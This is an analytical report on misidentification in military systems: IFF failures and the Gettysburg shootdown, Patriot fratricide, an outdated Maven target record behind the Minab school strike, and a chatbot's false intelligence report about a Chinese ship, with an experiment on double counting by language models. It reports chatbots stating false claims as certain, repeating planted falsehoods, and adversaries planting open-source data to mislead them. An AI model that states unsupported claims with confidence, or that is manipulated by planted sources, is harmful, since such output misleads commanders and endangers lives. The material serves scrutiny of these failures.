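A crew that starts with a 5% probability that a track is a missile, and trusts its equipment, will raise that probability to 84% when no friendly reply arrives. If the equipment misses half of all friendly replies, the correct figure is 10%. If the IFF receiver is not working, a missing reply provides no evidence about the track.

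The last column shows why a warning about the IFF might not have been enough. A crew that thinks its aircraft have landed still has an estimate of 50%, even when it knows the receiver is dead. Someone also had to tell the cruiser's crew that friendly jets were still in the air.

The ship's fault log would not have given the crew the right ratio directly. If each of the five failures in the last five hours had disabled the IFF for ten minutes, the system would have been down for a sixth of the time. That gives a ratio of about 6 and raises the probability of a missile from 5% to 24%. But this average does not apply when an operator can tell that the system is down, because the ratio is then 1. The receiver's current status is therefore more useful than its fault record. The label "unknown" omits that status, so it can mean either that a working system received no reply or that a broken one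 could not have received one.

Missing signals can also lead to double counting. Suppose that IFF replies and PPLI messages each go missing for 10% of friendly aircraft. If the failures are independent, the absence of both is 100 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly aircraft, which raises the probability of a missile from 5% to 84%. If one software fault always blocks both, the second absence adds no information, and the probability rises only to 34%.

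A reply that does arrive is still strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, even if the equipment is unreliable. Suppose the ship displays only half of all friendly replies but wrongly attaches one to a missile in one case in a thousand. A reply is then 500 times as likely to appear for a friendly aircraft as for a missile. If Eyer is right that an operator received a reply from the jet, it should have outweighed a later absence of replies, provided it belonged to that track. The old replies that lingered on the Gettysburg's displays would have made it harder to judge which track a reply belonged to.

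Orders can stop a crew from weighing the evidence at all. Eyer writes that ships under attack had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". This may be reasonable when IFF works and few friendly aircraft are nearby, but when IFF is failing, a lost reply from a friendly aircraft can become grounds to fire on it.

However, a captain can't hold fire whenever a missile is unlikely. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 40 sailors and a mistaken shot would kill two aviators. If the probability of a missile is only 10%, the expected deaths are four from holding fire and 1.8 from firing. A better estimate would help mainly by giving the captain a reason to spend a few seconds on another query or a call to the carrier. The finding that watchstanders had enough time suggests such a check was possible.

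### Separating equipment from training, fatigue and command

The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention equipment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed, although it reports the IFF malfunction.

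The passages TWZ quotes list the IFF and PPLI problems among the circumstances of the decision to fire, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system. If the launch block works as Eyer describes, a valid IFF reply would have prevented the launch whatever the crew believed. The equipment faults explain why the jets were "unknown" and why the safeguard did not work, but not why the crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed or why nobody with better information stopped the ship.

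Poor preparation accounts for much of the first error. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Air wing staff could not recall seeing anyone from the cruiser's air defence command at the strike rehearsal. The cruiser's crew had a few printed slides, which omitted the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand over targets. When the group reassigned strike jets to air defence, Hodges was surprised and called his superiors to raise concerns.

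The evidence for fatigue is weaker. Business Insider reports that fatigue may have contributed, and Task & Purpose quotes the investigators on "physiological and psychological factors" that may have reduced the watch team's understanding. Neither article links fatigue to a particular mistake.

Responsibility was also divided, with officers on the carrier controlling the defending fighters and the cruiser controlling missile defence. Shukla considers this division an important cause. The group operated under "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. This requires the superior to notice mistakes quickly, but the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

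Investigators found that the admiral in charge of the group should have prevented the shot at the second jet. That was a demanding standard because the launches were only about 40 seconds apart, but the longer delay is harder to defend. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft that night but did not fire.

The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also wrote that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him regain an understanding of the situation. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the deficient equipment made misidentification more likely, but that the order to fire was still inappropriate.

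### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

U.S. Patriot missile batteries had made similar mistakes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. In a third incident, the crew of a U.S. aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy system and attacked it.

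The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Shukla recounts that the battery guarding the base classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and fired in self-defence. The U.S. investigators thought the Tornado's IFF was probably not working. A separate Royal Air Force inquiry criticized the rules for classifying such missiles and found that the battery lacked the communications equipment to receive a wider air picture.

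The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found the same combination of weaknesses across the incidents. Mode 4, an earlier military IFF mode, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The committee was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. It also found that people tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft shared and matched their tracks, but the necessary links and software did not exist, and a battery could be "very much alone".

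With so many friendly flights, even rare errors were dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. The committee estimated that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million observations, one mistaken shot per million would be enough for two shootdowns.

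The same ratio shows that a missing reply should count for little by itself. With starting odds of 1 to 4,000, even a likelihood ratio of 100 gives only a 2.4% probability of a missile. This comparison is rough because a sortie is not the same as an encounter with a battery, and because radar measurements can often distinguish a ballistic missile from an aircraft. In the shootdowns, however, the target's classification was wrong.

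Patriot crews used a largely automatic procedure, and their training taught them to trust the software. The committee therefore recommended more operator control, better IFF and shared data. People were already more involved on the Gettysburg, where the captain and two senior watch officers took part in the engagement. The ship also had the data links that the Patriot batteries lacked. But the people in control did not know that their identification data were unreliable, so their involvement offered little protection against the fault.

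The committee also proposed safe return corridors, routes on which defenders would expect friendly aircraft. A corridor can protect an aircraft whose IFF has failed, but only if the defenders know the route and which aircraft are still due to use it. The Gettysburg's crew knew too little about the return plan and believed that everyone had landed.

In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, an incident that CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) describes as Kuwaiti friendly fire. That description does not establish whether missing identification data played a part.

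## An outdated record in the targeting system and the Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, with Tomahawk cruise missiles. The U.S. target record listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The record had once been correct, but nobody updated it for at least eight years after the site changed, whereas the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had misidentified aircraft within minutes of detecting them.

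Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg interviewed people involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation for an article that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). CNN has its own sources. Many later articles repeat one of these two outlets, so they add little independent confirmation. The Pentagon had still not released its report in mid-October 2026. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold it until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

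Reported death tolls differ. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Zachary Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents. Military Times gives at least 168 victims in total, so part of the disagreement may come from confusing the number of children killed with the total.

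### What Maven combines and how it presents targets

Project Maven began in 2017 as software that searched drone footage for possible militant hideouts. The data company Palantir has since developed it into the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources in one picture. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven largely from a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

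Users can list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. For each target, Maven can propose a unit to strike it, a direction of attack and a munition, and the user clicks on the combination they want. After a strike, the software can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Since late 2024 Maven has included Anthropic's language model Claude, which according to Military Times ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Klare writes that Anthropic has since lost its role as a military supplier in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

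The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 data inputs, while the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson gives a figure of more than 179 in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Neither figure comes with a definition of an input, and neither shows how many inputs cover a given building or how many draw on the same evidence.

Manson also says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. "Process" could mean anything from sorting a record to checking it, so these numbers do not measure how closely anyone examined each target. She describes an army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged the items, though she does not link him to Minab. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists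 from hours to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times. U.S. forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The Minab site entered Maven as an existing record with a classification already attached, so the error could occur without the software recognizing anything in an image. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, on that separate task of recognizing objects, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%.

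### How the site changed while the record stayed the same

According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the U.S. database of potential targets and each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number. The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the MIDB still depends heavily on manual entry and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its planned replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

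The table combines the Los Angeles Times account with imagery dates from Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, a detailed summary of a CNN report of 7 July. The later reviews appear in a letter from senators that cites press reports (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

| Date | Changes at the site | U.S. analysts and records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School building and IRGC base share one compound | |
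| 2016 | A fence separates the school, which has its own entrance | |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible | |
| 2019 | | An analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the target database |
| After 2019 | | Analysts review the site several more times, but nobody updates the database |
| December 2025 | Dozens of children are visible in the schoolyard | |
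| February 2026 | | The site enters Maven with its old classification and becomes a recommended first-day target |

Other accounts date the wall to 2015 or 2017, but the difference barely affects the argument. The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation that Military Times cites. Much of the evidence needed to correct the record was therefore public.

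It is less clear what imagery the targeting staff used. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that they relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But the wall and the play markings were visible in commercial images by early 2019, seven years before the strike. The staff's image may have been older than reported or too coarse to show these details, or the people who looked at it may not have recognized a school. A newer image would have solved the problem of age, but the people looking at it might still not have recognized a school.

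Accounts of the label differ too. Officials told Bloomberg that the site was still classified as IRGC, while Newser, summarizing The Washington Post, reports that the building was labeled a factory. Both could be correct if the database had separate entries for the compound and the building.

### The warnings about old intelligence

CNN reported on 7 July, according to Harici, that automated warnings in the target database showed that intelligence on some Iranian targets was years out of date and needed another check. Adding a target to the strike list required a senior officer's approval, and senior commanders approved targets despite the warnings. Two of CNN's three sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

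Before the war, analysts tried to update thousands of records but did not finish. They started with moving targets and sites that threatened U.S. forces, and left fixed sites until later. As a result, the record for the IRGC facility beside the school was more than ten years old, as was much of the data behind the war's opening targets, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026).

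Putting fixed sites last leaves records uncorrected when a building's use changes but its location doesn't. The order makes sense if the main danger is that a target has moved, since a mobile missile launcher can leave within the hour while a building stays in place for years.

A Kalman filter gradually gives old measurements of an aircraft less weight, but unless the software adds a warning, an old label in a target record looks as reliable as a new one until somebody edits it.

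Even slow change matters when a target list is long. Suppose one military site in a thousand passes to civilian use each year. A ten-year-old record then has a 99% chance of still being right about the site's use. That may look good enough for a single target, but a list of 1,000 such records would contain about ten civilian sites. Faster software lets a command act on many more records in a day with the same 1% error rate.

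The warnings covered only the age of the intelligence, not any particular change on the ground. If most fixed sites in Iran carried the same warning, commanders could not have used it to tell which records were wrong. The analyst's 2019 note contained that detail, but it was in another system. This helps explain why commanders treated the warnings as routine, but it doesn't justify approving the targets without a check. With warnings on hundreds of records, they should have rechecked those records or struck fewer targets on the first day.

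It is not publicly known whether operators could see how old the Minab record was. CNN's sources say the warnings were in the database used to develop targets, but no published account describes what Maven displayed for this site. It may have shown the warning, a date next to the classification, or only the classification. Senior commanders may have known that the data were old while staff working in Maven did not.

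The investigators' interviews might settle the question, but Cohen reports that U.S. Central Command, which carried out the strike, has restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. As of early July, the Pentagon also had not asked the DIA for the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A U.S. official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, but another CNN source said that both could have gone ahead at once.

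### Why confirming a location does not confirm its use

More feeds would have helped only if they distinguished a school from a military building. Suppose the old record justifies a 90% probability that the building is military, or odds of 9 to 1. The table applies Bayes' rule separately to four further pieces of evidence, using invented figures.

| New evidence | Chance of seeing it if the building is military | Chance if it is a school | Probability that it is military |
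|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite image shows a building at the coordinates | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| A radar image shows the expected outline | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| A second database repeats the first one's label | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| An image shows play markings and a separate entrance | 1% | 60% | 13% |

The first two observations are accurate and independent of the record, and they make the coordinates more trustworthy. But like most of the radar measurements on the Vincennes, they do not help identify the target, so the probability stays at 90%. The third only repeats the first database's label, so it adds no evidence. The last has a likelihood ratio of 60 in favour of a school, although it comes from the same type of sensor as the first. An image's usefulness therefore depends on which question the analyst uses it to answer.

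Signals from the neighbouring base, which was less than 100 yards from the school according to Military Times, could have been misleading. Military radio traffic from that block would be just as likely whether the building was a school or a barracks, but a system that assigned the traffic to the building would appear to have fresh evidence of military use. No published account says this happened at Minab. If it did, it would be the same kind of association error as on the Vincennes, where an operator attached a signal from an airfield to an airliner.

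A target that has passed many reviews can pose a similar problem. Analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all take part in the steps between intelligence and attack. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that confidence in the site's military classification remained high throughout.

If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the mistake, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. If they all took the classification from the same record, they would tend to miss it together, and their approvals would be little more reliable than the record itself. For example, a lawyer can judge whether an IRGC facility is a lawful target, but that judgement is of no use if the facility is now a school.

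### Who should have caught the error

Officials involved in the Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven. The staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the data, but users of such tools often develop a different understanding of what the tools do.

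These statements are compatible because a contract can make the government responsible for the data while operators assume that the software has checked it. Their mistake would resemble the one on the Gettysburg, where the crew treated a missing IFF reply as evidence even though the equipment often failed to display replies.

Suppose a record has a 20% chance of being out of date. If Maven flagged 90% of outdated records and raised no false alarms, an unflagged record would have about a 2% chance of being out of date. If Maven did not check for outdated records, the chance would stay at 20%. The Los Angeles Times reports that after the strike Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind targets and flags inconsistencies, and that the function has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that Maven had no equivalent check in February, in which case staff could infer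 almost nothing from the lack of a flag.

Former officials blame the records and the people who maintain them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list the military has built up over decades. People would also have reviewed the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. In this account, AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. According to Klare, U.S. officials similarly told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

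This account convincingly explains where the error began, but not why it persisted once the site was in Maven. The officials who later described overreliance on AI were directly involved in the investigation. They were also anonymous, and both they and Palantir had an institutional interest in how blame was divided between the military and its supplier.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, faulted the command, saying that nothing excuses a failure to verify intelligence before a strike, according to The Decoder. He also described targeting as a neglected career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The shortage makes the missed updates more understandable, but it was also a known reason to doubt the records.

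U.S. doctrine provides for an optional check, called target vetting, on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. Skipping it would help explain why the outdated record went uncorrected. If vetting did take place, it missed a school with a public website, which would suggest that the vetters looked mainly at the existing record.

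Others emphasize the pace. The New Indian Express reported that the breakdown of negotiations left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. If an analyst needed half an hour to open a recent image of a site and search for its name online, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. That would have been demanding but probably possible in the time available. The deadline can explain why nobody caught the mistake in the final days, but not why the record had gone uncorrected since 2019.

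Central Command's civilian harm team, another possible check, did not review the Minab site. Officials attributed this both to staff cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site. There is some reason to think it would have, because these teams map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, which requires evidence from outside the target record.

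A United Nations fact-finding mission applied the duty to verify targets, regardless of who maintained the data. It concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to confirm that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

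### Whether fusion hid the error or kept the correction out

The better-supported explanation is that the military had combined too little information. The 2019 note described the change but never reached the database from which Central Command drew its targets. If the note was not among Maven's inputs, no weighting of those inputs could have made up for its absence.

But a connection alone might not have saved the school. Analysts looked at the site several times after 2019 without updating its record, and commanders approved targets despite warnings already in the system. A linked note could easily have been ignored too. The connection would have been more effective if it had automatically suspended the target until somebody resolved the conflict, much as a valid IFF reply is said to block a launch on the Gettysburg. That would also have suspended some genuine military targets, which is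 a serious drawback at the start of a war, but strikes on fixed buildings can usually be delayed for another check.

The evidence that fusion hid the error is weaker. Maven placed an old classification in a display that draws on more than 150 inputs, and some staff believed that the software had checked it. Both could have made the classification look better supported than it was. To show that Maven concealed the problem, investigators would need evidence that the record's age was visible in the source database but missing from the screen, or that reviewers took the number of feeds as confirmation, and no such evidence is public. Eight or nine separate systems might have made the record's age more obvious, but they would not have revealed the analyst's note unless one of them contained it.

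Some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and refer any conflicts to a person, according to The Decoder. Newswav reports that a play area was visible at the Minab site on Google Earth as early as 2017, so there would have been a conflict to flag. The comparison would also use evidence from outside the military record. A program that only re-examined the databases already linked to Maven could have found that the record was old, but not that an analyst had seen a school. A commander in a hurry could dismiss a flag from either program as easily as the old warnings.

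## A chatbot's false report on a Chinese cargo ship, 2026

Four unnamed people told CNN that the United States nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, during its war with Iran, because of a false intelligence report. An analyst had used a chatbot to write the report, which described the ship's cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Unlike the target record for the Minab school, which had once been correct, the claim about the ship was false from the start.

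Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. A dozen other outlets retold it within days, but all drew on the CNN article and added almost no independent confirmation. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* declined to discuss specific intelligence reports and said the department remained committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The news agency Europa Press received much the same statement, according to Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026).

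### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

The table is based on the more detailed retellings of CNN's article, mainly Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

| Step | What CNN's sources described | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Question | An analyst at Special Operations Command asks a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii | The wording of the question, and whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product |
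| Combination | The chatbot combines open sources with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications | Which documents it used |
| Conclusion | The cargo is nuclear-related | The real cargo, and how the chatbot reached its answer |
| Report | The analyst uses AI again to put the findings into the standard report format, then circulates them | Whether the report listed its sources, and whether anyone reviewed it first |
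| Preparations | Four sources describe a move to intercept the ship, and two of them armed personnel preparing to board | Where the ship was bound |
| Check | Officials examine the report more closely and halt the operation | Who asked for the check, and why so late |

The retellings disagree about whether the chatbot or the analyst combined the sources. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* quotes CNN as saying that the chatbot combined "open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence". In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed the combined material to the chatbot. An analyst who supplied the documents could have compared them with the chatbot's answer, but may never have seen them if the chatbot retrieved them itself.

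The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement a language model makes up. That may be right, but "misidentified the cargo" could also describe other errors. The chatbot could have misread a real entry in the manifest, such as an industrial pump with both civilian and nuclear uses. It could also have attached a real intercept about another ship to this one, an association error like the one on the Vincennes.

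### Why text can lose uncertainty that numbers keep

When the inverse-variance rule combines two radar measurements along a line, the result must lie between them and come with a variance. Both figures can be wrong, as the biased radar showed, but an engineer can recompute them from the inputs. Software that combines identities is similarly limited to a list of categories prepared in advance.

A language model has no such constraints. It produces text a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to how probable it is after the text so far. A probable continuation may be false, and the model can drop a "possibly" that was in its source or write a sentence that no source supports.

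An example with invented figures shows how much can disappear. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 on this route carries nuclear components. The manifest lists vacuum pumps, which are ten times as likely to appear for such a ship as for any other. An intercepted call mentions a sensitive shipment. This would have a likelihood ratio of 20 if the call concerned this ship, but it could equally concern any of five ships, so the ratio is only 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8. The odds are then:

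1/1,000 × 10 × 4.8 = 0.048, or a probability of about 5%

Linking the call to this ship raises the probability to 17%. If the model then writes "the ship is carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme", the reader will think the probability is close to 100%. Omitting "possibly" does more damage here than wrongly linking the call to the ship. A 5% chance would justify a closer look at the pumps, but hardly an armed boarding of a Chinese ship.

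People also add details when they combine or retell texts. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* describes the supposed components as headed to Iran. That is a natural guess, but CNN did not specify the ship's destination, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times.

### What the standard format removed

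The analyst's second use of AI made the false claim harder to doubt, though it probably did not create it. The original exchange with the chatbot would have shown what the analyst asked, whether the question was leading, and any doubts the chatbot expressed. Commanders instead received a report that The Maritime Executive describes as "formatted like any other", and they treated it as accurate. Similarly, a ship's crew that receives only the label "hostile" over Link 16 cannot see the evidence behind it.

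When people had to write such reports themselves, the format was weak evidence that somebody had worked through the material. Software can now produce the same format in seconds, so the format is no longer evidence of that work. Suppose that an alarming claim is right 80% of the time if an analyst has checked the originals, and 20% of the time if it is an unchecked chatbot answer. If half the reports now come from unchecked answers, a commander who cannot tell them apart should be only 50% confident in such a claim, but one who is still used to the old reports will be 80% confident.

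The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says the Pentagon had promoted its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, for both research and formatting documents. The analyst used AI for both tasks, but nobody has established that the tool was GenAI.mil. In Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a former senior official calls the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so whether the tool was a government or commercial product may matter little for accuracy.

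### An experiment on double counting by language models

Even if every document the chatbot used was genuine, some may have shared an origin. For instance, a news story about a suspicious shipment could come from an official who had leaked the same intercept. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested how language models handle shared evidence, using problems with a computable right answer.

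Each problem has a hidden yes-or-no fact with a starting probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each provide three reports about it, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The problems differ in dependence, the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. At a dependence of 0, the three reports err independently despite sharing a source label, and at 1 they are copies. At the other two levels, 0.3 and 0.6, the source itself may be wrong, and each report may also misstate the source's information.

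The prompt gave the models all of these numbers and identified which reports came from which source. The models had to reply with a probability that the hidden fact was "yes". Shao and colleagues compared each reply with the exact probability from Bayes' rule:

b = πL₁ / [πL₁ + (1 − π)L₀]

Here π is the starting probability, L₁ is the chance of seeing those six reports if the fact is "yes", and L₀ is the chance of seeing them if it is "no". To calculate these chances, a program adds up the cases in which each source is right and those in which it is wrong. If a source is right with probability a, and each report garbles it with probability e, three reports of "yes" from that source contribute:

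L₁: a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³

L₀: (1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³

At a dependence of 0.3, a is about 0.75 and e is about 0.20, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.9. The ratio is 1.9 for one report and 6.4 for three independent reports, so the second and third reports add some evidence, but much less than the first. Six yes-or-no reports can form only 64 patterns, so a computer can calculate them all.

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. The table shows the results of that rule when all six reports are "yes" and the starting probability is 50%.

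| Dependence | Exact probability | Counting each source once | Counting every report in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 78% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 78% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 78% | 98% |
| 1 | 78% | 78% | 98% |

Counting each source once is correct only when its reports are copies. Averaged over all the patterns, this rule is less accurate than counting every report at dependences of 0 and 0.3, and more accurate at 0.6 and 1. The experiment counted each source's earliest report. Taking the majority of the source's three reports and counting that once would have cut the average error score at a dependence of 0 from 0.045 to 0.019.

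Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 problems to four commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. (Two open-weight models served as a supplementary check.) Each model saw every problem in four versions:

- the six reports in order of arrival;
- the same reports grouped by source;
- the reports with an instruction to use only each source's earliest report and count it once;
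- the reports with a note that copies add nothing, but that different reports from one source may add something.

The next table shows how much weight the models, without any instruction, gave to three agreeing reports from one source, where 1 is the weight of a single independent report. The last column shows how the count-once instruction changed the error score when the reports were independent. The error score is the average squared distance from the exact probability.

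| Model | Weight at a dependence of 0.3 (correct: 1.702) | Weight at a dependence of 0.6 (correct: 1.274) | Effect of the instruction on the error score at a dependence of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 1.700 | 1.274 | Worse by 0.0440 |
| Sol | 1.702 | 1.275 | Worse by 0.0441 |
| Haiku | 2.640 | 2.177 | Worse by 0.0295 |
| Luna | 0.672 | 0.782 | Better by 0.0140 |

When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol gave almost exact answers without the instruction. When given it, both followed it to within 0.001 in all 744 problems and so discarded two thirds of the evidence, which left their answers typically off by 21 percentage points. Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 problems, but its answers improved. Its unaided answers had stayed too close to the starting probability, and the instruction probably led it to make more use of the reports.

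Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level. When the three reports were copies, it gave them a weight of 2.9, which is almost complete double counting. The instruction improved its error score for copies by 0.030, about as much as it had worsened the score for independent reports.

A model can therefore follow an instruction without improving its answers, and Shao and colleagues argue that developers should measure the improvement for each model. A test that measured only whether models followed the instruction would have ranked Opus and Sol above Luna on the independent reports, even though the instruction made Luna's answers better and the other two models' answers worse.

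They registered two main tests in advance. In the first, the four models on average adjusted their weights to the dependence, scoring 0.259 on a measure where ignoring the dependence gives 0 and the exact answer gives 0.428. Opus and Sol account for most of this, and the intervals for Haiku and Luna both include 0. The second test found no detectable difference between how much grouping reports by source helped with copies and how much it helped with independent reports (0.0004, 95% interval −0.0023 to 0.0031). Grouping had little effect on average at any level, so just showing a model which reports share a source is unlikely to prevent double counting.

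The experiment cannot show what went wrong with the report on the ship. The chatbot is unknown, and no public account mentions double counting. The models in the experiment had an easier task, because the prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how dependent they were on each other. An analyst with a manifest, some intercepts and a few web pages has no such figures. Opus's near-perfect scores show that it can do the calculation when given these figures, but not that it could recognize a leaked intercept in a news story. Each answer was also a single probability, so the experiment could not detect an invented claim about cargo.

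Its findings do matter for choosing a remedy, because giving every chatbot the same instruction about shared sources could improve one and make another worse. A military command would have to test each of its chatbots to find out which.

### Planted data in open sources

Combining open and secret material also makes it easier for outsiders to influence the result. An adversary may only need to publish a web page to plant a false claim in open sources, whereas planting one in a classified database requires breaking into it or deceiving the people or sensors that supply it. Once a chatbot has merged the open and secret material, the false claim can appear in a classified report beside genuine intercepts, and readers may trust it as much.

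Commercial chatbots had already repeated a similar story, that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. It was the most widely repeated falsehood when NewsGuard (2025), a company that tracks false claims online, tested 11 chatbots in June 2025 and found false information in 94 of 330 answers. NewsGuard's *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War* quotes an answer in which Meta's chatbot attributed the story to flight-tracking data, which made a rumour look like a sensor reading.

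Blachez (2026), in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, found the same weakness during the 2026 war. When asked about false claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-aligned outlets, Le Chat repeated them 50% of the time in English and 57% in French. France's armed forces ministry also uses Mistral but says its version is a completely different, customized tool.

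These tests presented the chatbots with known falsehoods, so they do not show how often an analyst's ordinary question would return planted material. No published account suggests that anyone planted data about the Chinese ship.

A likelihood ratio can express the danger. Suppose a web page about nuclear cargo would appear for 50% of ships that carry it and 1% of ships that do not, a ratio of 50. If somebody is planting such pages and the 1% rises to 25%, the ratio falls to 2, but the page looks the same. An analyst can limit the risk by asking the question again without the open sources. If the alarming conclusion disappears, it depended on material that anybody could have written.

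### Which safeguards would have helped

CNN's sources said different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no common standard for verifying their output. Some intelligence officials said the technology was putting analysts under pressure to work faster. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny.

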